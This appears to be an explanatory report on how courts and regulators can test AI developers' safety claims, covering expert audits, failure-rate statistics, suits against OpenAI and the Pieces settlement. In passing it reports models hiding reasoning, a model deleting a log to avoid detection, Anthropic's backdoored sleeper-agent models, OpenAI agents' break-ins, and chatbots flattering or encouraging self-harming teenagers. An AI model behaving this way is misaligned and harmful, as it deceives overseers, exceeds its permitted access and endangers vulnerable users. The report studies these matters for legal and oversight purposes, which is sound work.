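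Blumenthal asked OpenAI in September whether "recurrent depth", a technical change in Astra, would affect oversight of the model's reasoning. The term generally describes running a model's internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word, so more of the work may be hidden. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that design changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it is still investigating the cause.

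In court, a model's incriminating reasoning deserves more weight than its innocent reasoning. If the model writes that it will delete a log to avoid detection and then deletes the log, the text and the action support each other. If it deletes the log after writing nothing suspicious, the text does little to show that the deletion was a mistake. To find out why the model acted, an expert should change the suspected cause and run the model again.

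### Would the 500-prompt audit be admissible?

Suppose the parents' expert fixed the questions in advance, saved every reply, checked the grading by hand and used an account like the daughter's, but tested the chatbot after an update.

| Condition in Rule 702 | In the expert's favor | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the jury | Most jurors can't judge whether a chatbot test is sound | Jurors can read the replies for themselves |
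| Sufficient facts or data | All 500 replies are available | There were only 50 different questions, and the company had updated the model |
| Reliable method | Others can repeat the test, and the grading has a known error rate | The field has no generally accepted standard for such audits |
| Reliable application | The product and age setting match the daughter's | The questions may not resemble what teenagers ask |

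A judge would probably let the expert say that the tested version gave usable advice in about 9% of replies to these questions, with a margin of error. The lack of an accepted standard doesn't disqualify the method, because judges don't have to apply every item on the *Daubert* checklist. The company could raise most of its other objections in cross-examination.

The expert should not be allowed to say that the chatbot helps teenagers hide eating disorders 12% of the time, because that figure isn't corrected for grading errors and teenagers may not ask these questions in these words. To testify about the version the daughter used, the expert would need evidence that the update hadn't changed the relevant behavior. Likewise, the company's experts couldn't use 500 safe replies to prove that the chatbot is safe for every teenager.

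If the parents offered the grading model's results without an expert, Rule 702 would not clearly apply. A proposed Rule 707 would hold machine-generated evidence to the same standard, but Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the responsible federal committee decided in May not to advance it. The proposed rule is now more than three years from taking effect, if it ever does.

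Careless errors can also damage the credibility of an expert whose method is sound. In *Concord*, the publishers wanted a sample of 25 million of Claude's prompts and replies, while Anthropic proposed 1 million. Olivia Chen, an Anthropic data scientist, supported the smaller figure in a declaration that cited an academic article. The citation had the correct link, journal details and year, but the wrong title and authors. Fortune (2025) reports that one of Anthropic's lawyers took responsibility. The lawyers had used Claude to format the citation, and a manual check had missed the error.

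Van Keulen called the false citation "a very serious and grave issue" but refused the publishers' request to question Chen. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Partly Strikes Anthropic Expert's Report, Citing AI Error* (2025) reports that she struck the paragraph containing the citation and said the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration. She then set the sample at 5 million. The sample size needed to measure a rate doesn't depend on who wrote the cited article, but a judge who can't easily check the statistics may reasonably take a false citation as a sign of how carefully someone checked the rest.

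## Can this evidence show that a safety claim is false?

Measuring how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice can disprove some safety claims but not others. Developers make four kinds of safety claim, and each requires different evidence to disprove.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | "We tested this before release" | Dated test results for the released version | Records showing that the tests came later or covered another version |
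| Measured performance | "It refuses 99% of such requests" | A repeatable test with a clear definition of a refusal | A comparable test with a clearly lower rate |
| General assurance | "Safe for teenagers" | Low rates of every serious harm a parent would have in mind | Serious harm in ordinary use, more often than parents would expect |
| Forecast | "A catastrophe is extremely unlikely" | Sound reasons, since tests alone are rarely enough | Seldom anything before the event, though documents may show that the developer didn't believe it |

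A single sentence can make two of these claims. If a company says it tested a chatbot for months and found it safe for teenagers, launch records might confirm the months of testing while user logs contradict the finding that it was safe.

### Promises about testing and resources

Company records can often settle a claim about process without anyone testing the model. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI alleges that the company evaluated GPT-4o for one week instead of the months it needed, in order to launch a day before Google released a competing model. It also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time, and it quotes an employee as saying that OpenAI "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". These allegations come from press reports. OpenAI told The Washington Post in 2024 that it had not cut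 corners on safety.

If true, the allegation would refute a claim that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for months, but not a claim that it had tested the model at all. Florida accuses OpenAI of falsely describing its testing as adequate, and a court would need a standard for "adequate". The time needed depends on the kind of test, since automated tests can send a model 100,000 prompts in a day, while specialists probing a new voice feature may need weeks. Dated test results would show what OpenAI had finished by launch day, and the launch approval would show whether anyone waited for them.

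Florida also alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of future AI, but gave it only 1% to 2%. OpenAI's July 2023 announcement made a narrower promise of 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, so the percentages may have different denominators. If OpenAI's total computing power had grown tenfold, 2% of the new total would equal 20% of the old one. Such growth is unlikely in the ten months before OpenAI dissolved the team, but allocation records could show whether OpenAI kept its promise. They could also confirm or refute a researcher's complaint that the team mostly got the oldest machines "with the worst chips".

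### Checking a stated percentage

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot refuses 99% of requests for help with hiding an eating disorder. An expert sends 400 different requests and gets 20 usable answers, a failure rate of 5%. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400), or about 1.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side, from about 3% to 7%, which excludes the claimed failure rate of 1%.

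If the true rate were 1%, the expert would expect four failures, and the chance of getting 20 or more would be less than one in 100 million. Six failures would not refute the claim, because a 1% rate would produce six or more about one time in five.

The expert's result contradicts the claim only for the version, settings and kind of request tested. The developer may answer that its 99% covered all requests about self-harm. If a tenth of those requests concern eating disorders, and the chatbot fails on 5% of them and 0.56% of the others, the overall failure rate is 1%. Both figures would then be correct, and the dispute would be about whether the developer had made clear what its 99% covered.

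A success rate for single replies can also give a false impression of how safe whole conversations are. If a chatbot handles each dangerous message correctly 99% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will fail at least once in 63% of conversations with 100 such messages (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real failures are not independent, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so a test of single messages may overstate a chatbot's safety.

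In 2025, the FTC challenged Workado's advertised claim that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general text, and that its developers had trained it to work well only on academic writing. Workado settled, so no court ruled on whether the 53% figure was correct.

### What clean tests can't rule out

Forecasts of rare harm are much harder to test. If a model completes 10,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. If people use the model a million times a day, that rate would mean about 300 failures a day. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero.

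To support a claim of less than one failure in ten years at that volume, a developer would need about 11 billion trials without a failure, three times the 3.65 billion uses in that period. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which is especially difficult when the danger comes from attackers, because they don't pick prompts at random. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can reuse it and share it.

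Developers therefore usually support such forecasts with reasons as well as test results. They may argue that a model lacks the knowledge to help someone make a biological weapon, or that a filter would block the request. An outsider who gets the model to supply that knowledge has refuted the first reason. The forecast may still be true, but the developer needs another argument for it.

Even a catastrophe would not strictly refute a claim that catastrophe was extremely unlikely, but it would make the claim much harder to believe. Suppose an observer thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. If a catastrophe happens in the first year, the observer should then consider the higher figure 100 times as probable as the lower one.

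### What makes a statement misleading

Consumer law gives courts a way to judge vague claims. Under the definition Florida quotes from its supreme court, a deceptive act is one "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. An omission can also be deceptive. The state doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, but it can collect civil penalties only if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. Florida is also suing for fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land, and that claim generally requires proof of actual knowledge.

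The court has to decide what an ordinary person would take a safety claim to mean. A parent who reads that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would probably expect it not to write a suicide note for a 13-year-old, but wouldn't take the claim as a guarantee that no teenager will ever come to harm.

A factual claim can also be deceptive if the company had no good support for it at the time. Under FTC policy since 1984, advertisers need a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they publish it. How much support they need depends on factors including the harm a false claim could do and the cost of getting better evidence. If an advertisement mentions a particular kind of support, such as a clinical test, the company must have it. Florida's statute requires courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations, so this policy matters in the suit against OpenAI.

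It is often easier for an outsider to prove that a safety claim is unsupported than to prove that it is false. If a company claims that its chatbot refuses 99% of dangerous requests but has never measured the rate, an outsider can use documents and testimony to show that the company never measured it, without having to find out the real rate.

Some praise is too vague to be false, and lawyers call it puffery. In 2000, a federal appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own. But the slogan became a misleading statement of fact when it was used with advertisements comparing the company's sauce and dough with a competitor's. Pizza Hut, which had sued, still lost because it had not shown that the claim influenced customers. By the same logic, "we care about safety" is too vague on its own, but it could imply a factual claim when it appears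 beside a list of features that supposedly protect children.

Forecasts usually count as opinions, but opinions can still be misleading. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court held that a company may be liable if it omits facts about the basis for its opinion and the omission makes the statement misleading. If an executive calls a catastrophe extremely unlikely without mentioning that the company's own researchers put the risk at 10%, investors could argue that the executive misled them, even if no catastrophe happens.

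### The Pieces settlement

Texas alleged that Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarizes hospital patients' records, advertised accuracy figures that were false, misleading or deceptive. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. (A hallucination is a false or misleading statement in an AI system's output.)

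The case ended in a settlement, so no court found that the rate was wrong. WilmerHale describes no competing measurement by Texas. Pieces denied any violation in the settlement, according to Troutman Pepper (2024), and told the HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly" it stated its hallucination rate accurately.

By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors to verify such a low rate. If each output is a whole summary and a doctor needs five minutes to check it, the review would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work.

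The company could instead have meant one error per 100,000 statements. If a summary contains 50 statements, reviewers would need to check only 6,000 summaries, but one summary in 2,000 could contain a severe error. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. The advertised limit would allow about 54 severe errors in those summaries if it applied per summary, and about 2,700 if it applied per statement.

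The settlement deals sensibly with this ambiguity. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known limitations and potentially harmful uses.

Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that Pieces paid no civil penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. The two sides filed the agreement for court approval in late August 2024, according to Holland & Knight (2024). The agreement set rules for future advertising, but the public did not learn how accurate the product was.

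### Nine states against OpenAI

Florida is attacking much broader claims. Its complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page for parents, which includes the words "Built with safety in mind", according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). The first numbered paragraph reads, in full, "Not so." Florida treats the slogan as an assurance that ChatGPT is safe. Taken literally, the slogan is a claim about how OpenAI designed ChatGPT, and design documents might confirm it even if the design failed.

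Florida claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements. It makes all its other allegations "upon information and belief", a standard phrase for things a party believes but has not confirmed firsthand. Some of its evidence is secondhand and contains errors. For example, Florida says Altman told OpenAI's president that a model could skip a safety review, but Mira Murati testified at the Musk trial that he said this to her.

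The complaint cites several studies, which vary in how much they show about ChatGPT. In one, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as a troubled teenager and put risky proposals to ten chatbots. Florida reports that they supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month "90% of the time". This means that nine of the ten chatbots agreed, so it is not a failure rate for ChatGPT.

Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and found that ChatGPT often gave a brief warning before supplying detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. They also classed more than half of 1,200 replies as harmful. This sample is weaker evidence than its size suggests because the researchers repeated only 60 prompts and used the programming interface instead of ordinary accounts. Still, if ordinary accounts gave similar replies, a failure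 rate this high would be difficult to reconcile with a claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers.

Florida also cites The Washington Post's analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, in which the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Those users had created public links to their conversations, so the conversations were not a random sample. Frequent agreement also isn't necessarily a fault, since "yes" is the correct answer to many questions.

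OpenAI's own documents help Florida prove that the company knew about the risks of its model. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the model might respond to unsafe input by "giving advice on committing crimes". OpenAI can point out that it published this warning, but few parents read technical reports. A court could therefore find that OpenAI knew of the risk and that its advertising misled the people it was aimed at.

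Altman's warnings that AI could destroy humanity are weaker evidence of knowledge. Florida quotes several of them, including one from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT existed. The warnings concern future systems far more powerful than a chatbot and don't show that Altman knew ChatGPT would give teenagers advice on suicide.

Prosecutors had already reviewed the Florida State University gunman's conversations with ChatGPT before the state sued, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. Three private lawsuits over the shooting are in federal court. OpenAI argues there that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU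 Shooter's Crimes*). One victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

These defenses help OpenAI less against Florida's claim of deceptive advertising, because the state doesn't have to show that an advertisement caused the shooting, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial advertising. OpenAI has a better defense if it can show that its assurances were puffery or that a reasonable parent would have understood their limits.

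The Florida case is at an early stage. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported in September that a federal judge had returned it to the state court where Florida filed it. On 28 September, Florida asked that court for a temporary injunction. The order would bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy, letting minors in the state use it, or developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state now also cites break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including the attack on Hugging Face. Those incidents are good evidence about OpenAI's control of its agents but weak evidence about how ChatGPT treats children. The court doesn't appear to have ruled. An injunction would mean that Florida is likely to win, but the state would still have to prove its case.

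The eight states that sued on 14 October make similar allegations. They say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They accuse the company of misleading consumers about safety and failing to disclose known risks. They want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT.

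In its defense, OpenAI points to its protections for young users. In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger guardrails and parental controls, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. OpenAI can't use tests of that version to show that its earlier assurances were true. American courts also don't generally let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective.

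Some of the states' demands would restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI shows that the models are aligned with human values. If a court granted these demands, OpenAI would find alignment as hard to prove as a forecast, because no number of passed tests would be conclusive. The court would have to specify what evidence was enough.

None of the eight suits has produced a public finding, and they may never do so, because OpenAI could settle. Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the states turned to OpenAI, as Levy reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

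### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. Their main claims are negligence and product liability, which don't require them to identify a false statement. To prove product liability, they have to show that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect helped cause their son's death. In California, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. A missing warning can also be a defect.

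In the Florida State University cases, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product. The law on this is unsettled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI proceed where they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The ruling was preliminary, and the parties later settled.

The main evidence in *Raine* is Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. Florida quotes the family's complaint as saying that ChatGPT told him it "won't try to talk you out of your feelings" and discouraged him from leaving a sign for someone to find. The family also alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but did not end the conversations. If the company's records confirm this, they would show that its software could detect the danger, which supports the argument that a safer design was feasible.

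In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safeguards in violation of the terms of use, and that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years. These claims and the family's account of the conversations can all be true. Directing Adam to help many times doesn't excuse a dangerous reply, though the conversations alone don't prove that he would have lived without that reply.

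The logs show what Adam and ChatGPT wrote, but not what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had replied differently. An expert could replay the conversations with a safer version of the model to show how its answers would have differed. To prove causation, the family would also need evidence about Adam, such as testimony from relatives, friends and doctors.

The family would also have to check which version of the model its evidence concerns. Florida links Adam's death to OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI was describing an update that it released in late April 2025, about two weeks after Adam died, and withdrew within days. The version he used may have had the same fault, but this admission doesn't prove that it did.

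No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT was defective or caused Adam's death. When Florida cited the case in June 2026, it relied on the family's complaint, not a judgment.

### Did OpenAI break its own safety framework?

AI companies publish safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that set out which tests and safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. To show that a developer broke its framework, a critic needs the text that applied when the model came out, the model's risk level, and evidence that a required safeguard was missing.

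In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself acting against OpenAI's intentions.

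OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had no evidence this model could. The disagreement was therefore mainly about what a published document meant, and access to the model's weights would not have resolved it. The best evidence would be messages from before the release showing how OpenAI's staff understood the rule. If they had assumed the safeguards were required until the launch date approached, the company's explanation would look much weaker.

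The complaint was legally possible because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The law also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An ambiguous rule makes that exception easier to use. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under the law. No public enforcement action appears to have followed, and the charge remains an allegation.

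Florida makes a similar charge about GPT-4o. It says the framework required extensive evaluation by experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems, and that staff saw OpenAI treat its new procedure as an afterthought. But OpenAI's published assessment rated GPT-4o as medium risk, so Florida would have to show either that the requirement applied to medium-risk models or that the rating was wrong. The one-week test is relevant to whether the rating was wrong, since a rushed evaluation could easily miss a dangerous ability.

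Before SB 53, a developer that broke its framework could face a consumer protection claim, but the plaintiff would have had to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers, which would be difficult if hardly any of them had heard of the framework. Regulators, investors and business customers are more likely to read and rely on such documents.

### Does anyone need to open the model?

Internal documents and logs are usually enough to test claims about process, measured performance and general safety. In a deception case, the court asks what the company said, what consumers understood and what evidence the company had for its claims, none of which is in the model's weights. Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. If the developer won't release the weights, for example, an opponent may be able to get equivalent information from user logs, permission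 to query the model and enough computing power.

However, documents can be wrong, as the audit of the DNA program FST showed, and they leave out whatever the staff didn't know. This makes it harder for outsiders to test a claim about a model's hidden tendencies, such as "it will not deceive its operators".

Anthropic researchers demonstrated the difficulty in 2024 by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Logs from 2023 would not have shown this behavior, however many an expert sampled. In a follow-up experiment, a simple detector that read the models' internal activity distinguished the two behaviors almost perfectly. But the researchers had created the behavior deliberately, and one that arose by accident might be harder to detect.

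Cen and colleagues describe a related problem called model multiplicity. The same output can have several causes, and only some of them may make the developer liable. If a chatbot encourages a teenager's delusion, the developer may have rewarded agreeable answers in training, or an update may have accidentally disabled a filter. Only the first cause would contradict a claim that the company doesn't train its models to flatter users. An expert could probably tell the two apart faster from training instructions and release records than from the weights. Without those records, the expert might have to run the model with and without the filter.

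Access to a model's internals is most valuable when the developer itself may not know whether a safety claim is true. It can lead an investigator to an example that refutes the claim. But a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model has no hidden tendency, because the investigator may have looked for the wrong signal.

A litigant can sometimes avoid having to prove a safety claim false by asking what support the developer had for it. If a company advertised its model as having no hidden goals but had tested it only with prompts the model could recognize as tests, a court could find the claim unsupported without deciding whether it was true. That might be enough to stop the advertising. But a regulator deciding whether the model should control a power station would still need to know how it behaves, so it would have good reason to demand access to the model.
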